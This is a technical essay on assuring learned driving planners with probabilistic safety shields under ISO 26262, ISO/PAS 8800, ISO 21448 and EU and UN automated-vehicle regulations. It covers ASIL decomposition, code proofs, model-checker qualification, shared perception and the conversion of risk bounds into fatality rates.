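ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, appeared in 2024. Thomas and Conrad say it covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements. It complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and adapts their approach to machine learning. According to Werling and colleagues, the focus moves from the implementation to the data and the tools. An assessor of a planner would therefore spend less time on the program that runs the network and more on how the developers collected the training scenes and whether those scenes include people half hidden by vans.

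Before this guidance existed, engineers had to construct the argument themselves. Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues did so in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* for a Porsche system that classifies the road as dry or not dry from tyre noise. In an earlier version, the chassis software limited how strongly it reacted to the classification, so QM was enough. The engineers then considered relaxing these limits, which led to an ASIL B requirement that the system not report "dry" on a road that isn't.

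Burton and colleagues planned to apply the usual ASIL B methods to the hardware and the conventional software, and made a separate case for the accuracy of the classifier. They listed the properties of tyres, road surfaces and the surrounding air that might cause it to make errors. Even for this simple function there were too many combinations to test, so they used expert judgement to reduce them, for example by testing only the smallest and largest tyres. They also made the system output "not dry" when its predictions conflicted. They consider the resulting case convincing, but they had picked a learning method whose internal prototypes experts could inspect. A large neural network for driving would be harder to inspect.

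ISO/PAS 8800 accepts error rates and other performance figures as targets for a learned component. But Werling and colleagues object that it assumes somebody has already derived these targets from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, which they say nobody has done for systems at Level 3 and above. (At Level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions and the driver has to take over on request.) A planner's developer can therefore use the specification to organise evidence for a target of 1 error in 10,000 crosswalk encounters, but has to justify the target itself by other means.

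ISO 26262 may also change. In January 2024, the certification company UL expected the third edition in 2027, with updates for artificial intelligence among its topics (*What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, 2024).

### Whether every known error needs a fix

Werling and colleagues consider the "paradigm of resolving any identified error" to be the greatest obstacle to using ISO 26262 for automated driving. Their example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m in the measured distance. No current perception system can do this every time, so intensive testing will always find violations. Engineers can improve the system, but a new combination of light, rain and clothing may make it fail again. ISO 26262 allows a remaining failure rate only for random hardware failures.

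Werling and colleagues treat a pedestrian appearing in the lane and a brake system failing as chance events that belong in the same risk calculation. They say they cannot see how the measures defined in ISO 26262 could be used to validate the safety concepts it requires when the sensors are noisy.

The problem hardly arises when a driver is on board. A lane-keeping system can contain a simple limiter, developed to ASIL D, that prevents extreme steering. The driver can correct the moderate errors that remain, so these are usually rated only QM. Field tests can then show that the error rate is acceptable, such as one failure in 1,000 hours. Like this limiter, a shield restricts a less trustworthy component, but it also depends on complex perception to locate pedestrians, which the limiter does not need.

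The argument against using a failure rate for software is that an average can hide a repeatable design error. Suppose a planner never slows for people kneeling at the kerb, who make up 1 in 100,000 crosswalk encounters. Its failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per encounter, ten times better than a target of 10⁻⁴, even though it fails every time it meets one of these people. In a fleet with five million crosswalk encounters a day, the error would happen 50 times daily.

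Hardware failures usually affect one car at a time, and a second processor can take over when the first one breaks. But two processors running the same planner would both ignore the kneeling person, which ISO calls a common cause failure. The planner's error rate would also change if the cars moved to a district where more people sit or kneel near the road. Salay and colleagues write that the guarantee on a learned component's estimated error rate is only statistical, and that the rate in operation may differ from even a correct estimate.

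The objection is convincing where developers know the cause of an error and can remove it. A manufacturer that has discovered the problem with kneeling people should not be able to leave it unfixed because the average is good enough. The objection is weaker for missed detections in sleet, where engineers have corrected every cause they could find and some errors remain. A workable rule would require developers to investigate every observed failure and correct any repeatable cause, and would accept a failure rate only for the errors that remain. People would still disagree about which errors are repeatable, because a neural network normally gives the same output for the same input, but noisy sensors almost never deliver the same input twice.

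This objection applies less to a shield's limit on each action than to a failure rate for the planner, because the shield compares risks in the current state instead of averaging over all encounters. If perception reports the kneeling person and the traffic model treats them as a pedestrian, the shield can block "keep speed" whatever the planner has learned. But averaging can also hide an error in the traffic model. If the 2% figure combines adults who almost never step out with children who often do, the shield will underestimate the risk at every school.

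### What formal verification would have to prove

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design or program meets its specification. ISO 26262 recommends it for both the software architecture and individual units at ASIL C and D, and makes no recommendation for or against it at ASIL A and B. The standard "highly recommends" inspection from ASIL B upwards, but does not highly recommend formal verification at any level. A manufacturer can therefore comply without a formal proof, and a proof does not replace the other methods.

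The theorems about shields concern mathematical objects, while the car runs a program. For the program, a proof would have to cover at least the following:

- **The comparison.** In every state, the program blocks each action whose computed risk exceeds the limit. If the calculation finishes late, the program executes the agreed fallback action.
- **The risk values.** The values it uses are never lower than the true values for the model. Value iteration that stops early fails this condition, because it approaches the true risk from below.
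- **The deadlines.** Any counter matches its formula. The counter in ProbGuard, which allows one cycle too many, would not pass.
- **The choice of action.** The program always has an action to execute, even when separate shields for several pedestrians have none in common.

Each of these statements is either true or false of the program rather than probabilistic, so developers can also write it as an ordinary software requirement, trace it to the code and test it. The manufacturer also has to use tool qualification to justify relying on the model checker, the separate software that fills in the table of risks.

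The proof does not verify the traffic model's 0.02 probability that a pedestrian steps out. This value would probably count as calibration data, which ISO defines as values that developers apply as software parameters after the build. A reviewer can check that the engineers entered their estimate and that nobody changed it afterwards, but checking the estimate itself requires counting how often real pedestrians step out.

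## Assigning the safety requirement to the shield

A manufacturer that cannot show that its learned planner meets ASIL D can try assigning the whole safety requirement to the shield and none to the planner. Engineers then develop the shield like any other critical vehicle software. This is probably the strongest way to conform to ISO 26262, because a shield can be a small program with a written specification and readable code.

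### Splitting an ASIL between two components

ISO 26262 permits this through ASIL decomposition. Developers replace one safety requirement with redundant ones, each sufficient to achieve the safety goal, and assign them to different components, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. They may then develop some of these components to a lower ASIL. According to No Magic, a maker of systems-engineering software, ASIL D has three valid splits:

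- C(D) + A(D)
- B(D) + B(D)
- D(D) + QM(D)

The letter in brackets is the ASIL before the split. A large neural network is unlikely to reach even A(D), because many of the software methods the standard prescribes do not fit it. That leaves QM(D) for the planner and D(D) for the shield, which has to achieve the safety goal alone.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a less demanding pairing, in which a monitor verified to ASIL B, for example, watches an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function and triggers a verified safe state if that component fails. By the list above, however, a monitor at B(D) must be paired with a component that also reaches B(D), and an AI component that is hard to verify is unlikely to reach it.

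QM(D) relaxes the requirements for the planner's software. But the numerical hardware targets stay at ASIL D after the split, as *Article #56*, a guide by the consultancy FS Micro, points out.

### The architecture of the crosswalk car

In the crosswalk car, a command would take this path:

1. Perception sends its list of objects to both the planner and the shield.
2. The planner runs on a large graphics processor and proposes "keep speed".
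3. The shield runs on a smaller safety processor with its own memory and power supply. It looks up the risk of the proposal in its table and sends on either "keep speed" or "slow down".
4. The brake and motor controllers accept commands only from the shield. If no valid command arrives for 200 milliseconds, the brake controller stops the car on its own.

This is a form of the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches a high-performance learned controller and a verified safe controller takes over when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this architecture for systems with learned components.

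The planner must not be able to make the shield fail. ISO 26262 calls this freedom from interference. A bug in the planner could overwrite the shield's table, use up its processor time or flood its data link. Separate processors prevent the first two, and the shield can discard excess messages. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) describes how different integrity levels restrict task allocation and memory isolation when both programs share a control unit. NVIDIA sells an operating system for such shared units, with a software layer that isolates safety-critical functions and a scheduler that makes their timing predictable.

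Decomposition also requires independence, meaning that the planner and the shield must not fail from a common cause, and a failure in one must not spread to the other. A shared power supply, for example, could disable both. Without sufficient independence, each redundant requirement keeps the original ASIL, so the planner would be back at ASIL D. The part of ISO 26262 on decomposition therefore also covers the analysis of dependent failures, according to its scope statement (ISO, 2018).

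In the crosswalk car, the shield cannot achieve the safety goal if step 1 gives it a wrong list of objects, so the perception it relies on has to meet ASIL D too.

### Two claims about the shield

Suppose the manufacturer writes in its safety case that "the shield is safe to ASIL D". This combines two claims:

- The shield's code implements its decision table correctly.
- The table keeps the car safe.

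The first is an ordinary claim about software. The second depends on how pedestrians behave, and flawless code will carry out a bad table perfectly. The two claims need different evidence:

| What the manufacturer has to show | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code follows the table | Traced requirements, tests, formal proof | The compiler, or software around the shield |
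| The answer arrives in time | Analysis of the worst-case running time | Delays from other programs on the chip |
| The table follows from the traffic model | A qualified model checker, or a separate check of its output | Mistakes in the model |
| The traffic model matches real traffic | New recordings, monitoring after launch | Rare events and changes in behaviour |

For the code, ISO 26262 explicitly requires a specification of the software safety requirements, verification of each unit, integration tests and tests of the embedded software, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises.

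### Proving that the code is correct

Aerospace engineers already produce such proofs for monitors, which are similar to shields. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for Copilot, a language in which NASA engineers write monitors for experimental aircraft. The paper distinguishes *validating* a monitor (showing that it enforces the intended properties) from *verifying* it (showing that the compiled code does what the monitor's author wrote).

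Copilot translates each monitor into the programming language C. The tool then proves that the original and the C version behave identically, in three parts:

1. Both start in matching states.
2. If their states match before a time step, they also match after it.
3. At every step, both trigger the same responses with the same values.

The first two parts together cover a run of any length. Scott and colleagues use the example of a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and switches the heating on or off. Parts 2 and 3 break down into 44 small statements, and 30 of them check that the program never reads or writes outside its memory buffer. An automatic solver proves them all.

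The tool also exposed bugs in Copilot, including unsafe memory access and incorrect C code. In one case, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. A similar error in a shield might affect only one value at the edge of a range, and a tester could easily miss it.

One of their case studies is a monitor that warns when a drone gets too close to another aircraft. The distance and time limits are inputs to the program, so the proof holds for any limits, even a minimum distance of zero. A proof of the shield's code would also hold if the table assumed that 0.02% of pedestrians step out instead of 2%.

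In their proof, Scott and colleagues trust the Clang compiler and analyse unoptimised code, even though the vehicle may run an optimised version. They also assume that the functions a monitor triggers, such as a braking routine, do not corrupt the monitor's memory. By default, the tool checks that both versions perform the same decimal arithmetic in the same order, but not that the results are accurate. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, an avoidance probability of 0.99999999 rounds to 1, so a risk of 10⁻⁸ would disappear from the table without invalidating the proof. Engineers can avoid this by storing violation probabilities instead.

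None of this seems to be a serious obstacle for a shield. Scott and colleagues built the tool in just under a year, and monitors they verified with it have flown on NASA drones.

### Worst-case running time

The shield's decision must arrive in time to be useful, since a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in a tenth of a second. The C code that Copilot generates has no loops or recursion and uses a fixed amount of memory, which makes its running time much easier to bound. A shield that uses a lookup table can have the same structure. With seven pedal settings, it needs seven lookups per decision, however many pedestrians the table was built for.

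Heck and colleagues measured an average of thousands of decisions per second, but an assessor needs an upper limit on the time per decision on the car's own chip. For the NASA drones, the evidence of bounded time and memory came from randomised tests and measurements, which is weaker than a proof because the tests may miss the slowest case. For ASIL D, the manufacturer should add an analysis of the compiled program on the car's chip, including delays when several programs need memory at once. An online shield is harder to analyse because its model grows with the number of road users. Its designer would have to cap the model's size and specify what the car does when there are too many road users for the model to include.

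### Checking the model checker

The model checker does not run in the car, but a wrong number in its output goes into the shield's table. ISO 26262 has rules for software tools to address this kind of error, and the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, includes guidance on applying them. Developers first ask whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault or hide one, and then how likely they would be to notice the error. If they would almost certainly notice, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise they have to justify their trust in it, for example by validating it on cases with known answers.

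Checking each table with a second, much smaller program is probably easier than qualifying a large research program for ASIL D. For every state, the small program averages the recorded risks of the next states under each action, and checks that the state's own recorded risk is at least as high as the lowest average. If every state passes and every bad state has the value 1, no entry is below the true V_min. If the model checker stopped after one pass and recorded a risk of 0 for the pedestrian at the kerb, the small program would compute 0.0001 and reject the table.

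A shield with a relative threshold needs a further check, because a V_min that is too high is also dangerous. For example, a table with the value 1 in every state passes the test above, but the relative rule then compares 0 with λ × 0 and allows every action. For a finite horizon, the small program can recompute the risks one step at a time and reject values that are too high or too low.

### Testing the traffic model's probabilities

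To test the 0.02 probability that a pedestrian steps out, the manufacturer needs recordings of pedestrians whose data it did not use to build the model. If the probability is right and the pedestrians act independently, there is a 95% chance that between about 173 and 227 of 10,000 such pedestrians will step out. A count of 260 would show that the model underestimates the risk.

The comparison should be separate for each type of street and for cars that are slowing down. Developing the shield to ASIL D does not reduce errors in these values.

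### Checkers in production vehicles

Several companies, including the robotaxi company Zoox, describe an independent check on a learned driving system. In Zoox's own account, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), a collision checker uses "its own perception and algorithms" to determine whether the main system's planned trajectory is safe, and it can intervene. Zoox applies the ISO 26262 process to the sensors, computers, actuator controllers and their firmware, which it calls the robot platform. But it judges its driving software, including the checker, mainly by estimated collision rates.

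Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the learned model's trajectories. Einride, which makes driverless electric trucks, combines machine-learning-based driving with "an independent, deterministic safety checker".

NVIDIA says its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA has an end-to-end AI stack for core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack". The human driver remains responsible in this car. NVIDIA's diagram of its wider safety system (NVIDIA, 2025) shows safety guardrails between the planners and the vehicle's controls, which receive either a validated plan from the AI model or a fallback plan. The certification company TÜV SÜD has certified NVIDIA's operating system to ASIL D, but that certificate does not cover driving decisions.

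These companies have evidently found it practical to run a checker over a learned planner. None of the descriptions mentions a violation probability, so it is unclear whether any of the checkers computes one. A "deterministic" checker could still use one, since a shield that looks up probabilities in a fixed table always gives the same verdict for the same input.

### When planner and shield share their perception

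In 2025, Zoox recalled its software because of a rare perception failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a vehicle that was stopped or barely moving could set off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. Even with perfect code and a perfect table, a shield that used the vehicle's object list would calculate that setting off posed no risk to that person.

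Engineers usually respond by giving the checker its own perception, as Zoox does. Zoox's job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer* describes a collision avoidance system that processes raw sensor data with both geometric algorithms and deep learning. Separate algorithms protect against a mistake in the main perception software, but if both systems use the same sensors, mud on a lens can still affect both.

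Waymo's architecture connects planning and validation more closely, because its foundation model produces both the vehicle's trajectories and signals for validating them. An assessor would want to know which of the validation layer's inputs don't come from that model.

Separate perception is also harder to build for a probabilistic shield than for an emergency brake. An emergency brake has to detect solid objects in the car's path, which a simple geometric algorithm can do from lidar data, while the shield has to recognise a person at the kerb who may step out. If the shield's perception is too simple to distinguish a person from a post, the car has to slow down for every post.

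Researchers have proposed other ways to reduce the dependence:

- Zheng and colleagues want perception to report "unknown" when it is unsure, instead of passing on a guess. The shield could then treat an unknown object at the kerb as a pedestrian.
- *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a second monitor that detects scenes unlike those in development and testing. This would help with a flooded street, but probably less with a person behind an ordinary parked van.
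- Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, process each type of sensor in a separate branch of one neural network. The branches then merge, so a fault after that point affects everything. They leave the task of verifying independence to future work.

A second sensor chain with its own simple algorithms seems the most convincing option, but the manufacturer still has to measure how often both chains miss the same person.

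### Needless braking

A shield that brakes too readily can cause a collision. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h with another car 10 m behind, and the shield brakes at 8 m/s² for a pedestrian who isn't there. The driver behind reacts after one second, brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the car at about 35 km/h. If the shield had slowed the car at 3 m/s², the gap would have shrunk by only 3 m.

Unnecessary braking therefore needs its own safety goal and ASIL. Decomposition doesn't help here because the planner cannot overrule the shield. The shield and its perception have to meet this requirement alone, and making them more sensitive to pedestrians makes that harder.

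Designers can reserve hard braking for people already in the road and slow gently for those at the kerb. They can also include the car behind in the traffic model and set a separate limit for rear-end collisions, so that minor vehicle damage does not count as much as a pedestrian's death. Shinde and colleagues point out that inconsistent braking also makes other road users hesitate or react unpredictably. A traffic model can easily leave out these reactions.

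The shield can still brake for false detections. If it makes ten decisions a second and wrongly detects a person in the road once in a million decisions, it brakes hard unnecessarily about every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, this happens 360 times a day. Requiring three detections in a row before braking would prevent many of these cases, but it would delay every necessary stop by 0.2 seconds, or almost 3 m at 50 km/h.

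### Keeping the fallback available after a fault

The shield's risk figures depend on the car being able to brake. If the shield's processor fails, another component has to stop the car, and if the main brake fails, the car needs a second one. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) turns these needs into safety goals for vehicles in a depot. The brakes must stop the vehicle immediately despite any single failure, and an emergency stop must be available at all times. At normal speed in controlled conditions, both goals are rated only QM. At high speed in uncontrolled conditions, the first rises to ASIL B and the second to ASIL C.

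Einride's reply is to use redundant steering, braking, power, sensing and computing. The backup must also act within what ISO 26262 calls the fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from the fault to the point where harm can occur. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12 m to stop. If a fault occurs 20 m before an occupied crosswalk, the car has 0.57 seconds to detect the fault and start braking. If the backup brake manages only 5 m/s², that time drops to 0.05 seconds.

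Shinde and colleagues propose that the manufacturer record, for each type of fault and driving condition, how long detection took, when the fallback started, when the car reached a safe state and where it stopped. Fault-injection tests can provide this evidence.

Even with a redundant brake, the original table is no longer valid once the main brake fails, and the shield needs a second table calculated for the weaker backup. In some states, the car is safe with its main brake but already too fast for the backup. The manufacturer must either make the car drive slowly enough to avoid these states or include the probability of a brake failure in the total risk.

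### Planners that rely on the shield

A planner trained behind a shield may keep proposing unsafe actions. This doesn't formally invalidate the D(D) + QM(D) argument, since the planner has no safety requirement to meet, but the car needs the shield more often. If the old planner proposed "keep speed" towards a pedestrian once in 100 encounters and the one trained behind the shield does so every time, any failure of the shield is up to a hundred times as likely to result in an unsafe action.

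A second problem arises if the training program rewards the planner for getting its actions past the shield. Training would then steer the planner towards errors that the shield cannot catch. For example, if the table underestimates the risk at crosswalks near schools, the planner can learn to drive faster there because the shield permits it.

Developers can train the planner with a different traffic model from the one in the production shield and penalise it for every override. Before each release, they can also run the planner in simulation with the shield recording its decisions but not intervening, to measure how often the planner causes a collision by itself.

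## Meeting numerical risk targets in other standards and approval rules

A car whose shield meets ASIL D can still have too many collisions, because ISO 26262 sets no limit on collisions that happen when nothing malfunctions. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to define an acceptance criterion for this risk, and the EU rule for driverless vehicles includes a suggested number. A violation probability can support such a criterion, but engineers first have to convert the probability from a risk per drive in a traffic model into a rate of harm on the road.

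### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

In ISO 21448, the acceptance criterion is the risk that may remain, for example a maximum number of deaths per hour of driving. The validation target is the test result that is supposed to show that this criterion is met, for example a number of hours without a certain dangerous behaviour.

An annex to the standard connects the two through a chain of probabilities:

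rate of harm = rate of dangerous behaviour × P(exposure) × P(nobody prevents the accident) × P(severe harm)

Suppose a manufacturer allows 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour from one hazard, in which the car fails to slow for a pedestrian at the kerb. In the crosswalk example, the pedestrian steps out with probability 0.02, and a collision follows half the time. If one collision in ten is fatal, the probability that a failure to slow causes a death is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001. The car can therefore fail to slow at most once per 100,000 hours on average. By the zero-violation formula, about 300,000 hours without such a failure would show with 95% confidence that the car meets this limit. Testing the death rate directly would take about 300 million hours without a death.

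This thousandfold reduction in test hours depends on the three probabilities. If pedestrians actually step out 4% of the time, the same 300,000 hours support only a claim of 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. The first two probabilities are also in the shield's traffic model, so an error in that model would weaken both the shield and the test meant to check it.

The chain also covers only hazards someone has thought of. ISO 21448 therefore also calls for developers to search for unknown dangerous scenarios, such as the person kneeling at the kerb. For Level 3 and above, the standard suggests dividing a whole-vehicle criterion into performance targets for the vehicle's components. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard "stays vague on how to accomplish that" and only mentions the statistical methods needed.

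### The EU's indicative figure

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on fixed routes between hubs, as well as automated valet parking. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and derives validation targets from them, much as in ISO 21448.

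According to a footnote, manufacturers could consider a figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. They may use another metric or method if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's research centre, stresses that the footnote is only an example. A manufacturer could count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use injuries or collisions. It should compare a robotaxi with taxis and a shuttle with buses. The guidance also points out that accident statistics mix careful drivers with everyone else, and that the public may tolerate fewer crashes from automated vehicles. Both are reasons to choose a stricter figure.

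The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to letting manufacturers define the criterion, arguing that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should show that they meet them. The objection has some force, since a manufacturer could choose the metric, the comparison and the threshold to make its car look safer. But no single figure would suit every vehicle. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour may be ambitious for a city bus and far too lenient for a car that parks itself at walking pace. The approval authority therefore has to judge the criterion each manufacturer chooses.

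*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), an addendum to the guidance, quotes a passage of the regulation that requires evidence that a vehicle meets an overall validation target and that risk does not increase in any safety-relevant scenario. A shield that bounds total risk may not meet the second requirement, because most of the risk it allows may fall on one type of road. For example, a car that is very safe on main roads could meet a target of 10⁻⁷ overall and still fail because it is less safe than a human driver outside schools.

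The application form has an entry for acceptance criteria and another for the uncertainty of the results. The confidence level of a shield built from sampled data seems to belong in the uncertainty entry.

### Collisions the car has to avoid outright

The regulation also lists situations in which the probability does not matter. The car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h when it is driving at up to 60 km/h in towns and on rural roads. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

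For road users who move into the car's lane, the obligation depends on the time to collision, meaning the time left before impact if nobody changes speed. The car has to avoid the collision if that time is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the relative speed, β is a deceleration of 6 m/s², ρ is a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 seconds that the brakes need to reach full force. (This form reproduces the values the regulation lists.) At 50 km/h the result is 1.41 seconds, or just under 20 m.

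In the crosswalk example, a car that keeps full speed hits half of the pedestrians who step out. If the pedestrian was in plain view and walking normally, the car fails the requirement, even though only 2% of pedestrians step out. A shield with λ = 0.98 allows the car to keep its speed, so that threshold would be too loose even if the average risk were acceptable.

Engineers can write these requirements into the safety specification as fixed rules and let the shield enforce them with no tolerance for risk. They then need probabilities only for the remaining risk. This agrees with the guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues, who describe residual risk as the risk that the explicit requirements do not cover, including cases where a collision may be unavoidable.

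The rules for valet parking have the strictest wording. Since 2022, the EU has limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds the technical requirements for lifting that limit, starting with valet parking. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid "all collisions" with road users or obstacles in its path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. In one test, testers place the smallest object the system must recognise next to the parked car, and the car must not set off.

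A classical shield fits this wording better than a probabilistic one, and it may be practical at parking speeds because the car can nearly always stop. Cano Córdoba's parking shield allows some risk by design. A manufacturer using it would have to explain why that risk lies outside the requirement, for example because it comes only from people who run into the side of a stationary car.

### The UN rules and two further standards

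The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 come in two versions, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 is the approval regulation and has not yet entered into force. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each of these countries is expected to start bringing all or part of the text into national law, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

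Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that both versions apply from Level 3 upwards and require the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The published descriptions don't define this driver numerically. UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, and draft guidance in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the driver a general concept, asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and presumes no single approach to be better than the others. The numbers in one set of proposed amendments, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), specify a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a fallback manoeuvre and the recording of images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, not a level of risk.

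The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told the US road safety agency that the comparison with a human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also raised concerns about who would check the safety case. In the EU, an approval authority examines the evidence before the vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the agency mostly intervenes afterwards, so a safety case might get no review from outside the company. This is a serious concern for a shield, since a figure like 10⁻⁴ means little to anyone who cannot inspect the traffic model used to calculate it.

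The rules require manufacturers to support the safety case with simulation, track tests and road tests, and to show that each is credible. Sidley notes that under the draft, authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. A June 2026 UNECE proposal, also titled *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A model checker with a traffic model is arguably such a toolchain. Its limitations might include pedestrians who do not react to the car, positions rounded to 2 m, and a horizon of a few seconds.

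After launch, manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles and report on them. The EU rule already has a schedule for this, which Ciuffo and colleagues explain:

- Manufacturers report a collision "without delay" if somebody needs medical help, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a threshold.
- They have one month to report a safety problem that they need to remedy.
- Once a year, they have to show that the vehicles perform consistently with the assessment made before launch.

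Consumer Reports adds that regulators need the distance driven as well, because a count of crashes alone does not give a rate.

Collisions are rare, so authorities are also interested in earlier warning signs. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a study that the European Commission presented in October 2026, which used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A shield computes a risk for every action, so a manufacturer could test that risk estimate the same way. If it scored lower than the distance to the vehicle ahead, the traffic model would need improvement.

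Two other standards give structure to a manufacturer's safety work, but neither sets an acceptable accident rate, so the manufacturer still has to choose and defend its own. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case that addresses a long list of hazards and pitfalls. It also requires indicators that show after launch whether the case's claims still hold. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, draws on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and gives guidance on designing and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

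### From risk per drive to deaths per hour

Suppose the shield has a total risk bound of ν = 10⁻⁴ for a half-hour drive, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour then allows at most one violation in 2,000 to be fatal, assuming that each fatal violation kills one person.

Whether one death per 2,000 violations is realistic depends on what counts as a violation. If the specification includes stopping at yellow lights, most violations harm nobody. If it contains only "never collide" and the car drives among pedestrians at city speeds, one death per 2,000 collisions is far too optimistic. If there were one death per ten collisions, the rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, 200 times the EU figure, and ν would have to fall to 5 × 10⁻⁷ to meet that figure.

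The length of the drive matters just as much, because a per-drive bound can't be compared with an hourly target unless the duration is known. If the same bound of 10⁻⁴ applied to five-minute taxi rides, an hour would contain twelve rides, and at most one violation in 12,000 could be fatal to meet the hourly target.

A single violation probability also treats a bump at 5 km/h like an impact at 50 km/h. The designer can get a more useful figure by computing separate bounds for slow and fast collisions. In this invented example, each bound is for a half-hour drive:

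| Collision | Bound per drive | Per hour | Share that is fatal | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fast | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | about 10⁻⁵ | about 2 × 10⁻⁵ | | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is within the EU figure. With a single bound of 10⁻⁵ for all collisions, the manufacturer would have to assume that all of them might be fast, and the total would be 2 × 10⁻⁶. Separate bounds also let the shield select a slow collision over a fast one when it cannot rule out both.

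In the crosswalk example, the car has a collision risk of 0.0001 at each occupied crosswalk after slowing. With ten such crosswalks an hour and one death per ten collisions, this gives 10⁻⁴ deaths per hour, a thousand times the EU figure. The example's numbers are invented, but they show how far "safe with probability 0.9999" can be from the safety of ordinary traffic, where deaths are very rare even though people pass crosswalks all day.

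The converted figure would also omit some deaths. The EU's example counts all road users who die in accidents involving the vehicle, per hour of its operation. If the shield brakes hard for a plastic bag and a motorcyclist dies running into the back of the car, that death counts even if the specification doesn't cover rear-end collisions.

### How many hours of driving would be enough

A manufacturer that skipped the conversion and relied on driving alone would need about 3 × 10⁷ hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need more than eight years to log those hours, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

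The largest fleets are approaching this order of magnitude. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, that is about 18 million hours, or 60% of the 30 million required. However, the miles come from many software versions, and a single death raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, even if it happened because a speeding driver hit a stationary robotaxi.

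Test driving can also often fail cars that meet the target. A car with a true rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour has only a 5% chance of driving 30 million hours without a death, and a car ten times safer still has a 26% chance of failing. To rely on this test, a manufacturer would need a car much safer than the target, or much more driving.

Violations are easier to count than deaths. Supporting a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴ violations per hour takes about 15,000 hours without a violation, which the fleet of 1,000 cars drives in a day and a half. Monitoring after launch can refute the bound almost as fast. If the bound holds, the fleet should average at most two violations a day, or 60 in a 30-day month, and a count of 90 would be very strong evidence that the model is wrong somewhere. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the same fleet would have one death in about 1,000 days. Road data can therefore disprove a violation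 probability within weeks, which is perhaps the best practical argument for giving it to an authority alongside the death rate. The share of violations that are fatal remains hard to check.

The guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues describes three ways to estimate the residual risk with less driving:

- **Sampled scenarios.** The manufacturer simulates many versions of each scenario, with realistic sensor errors, and weights the results by how often the scenario occurs.
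- **Replayed drives.** It runs the current software against recordings of whole trips and estimates how many collisions would have happened.
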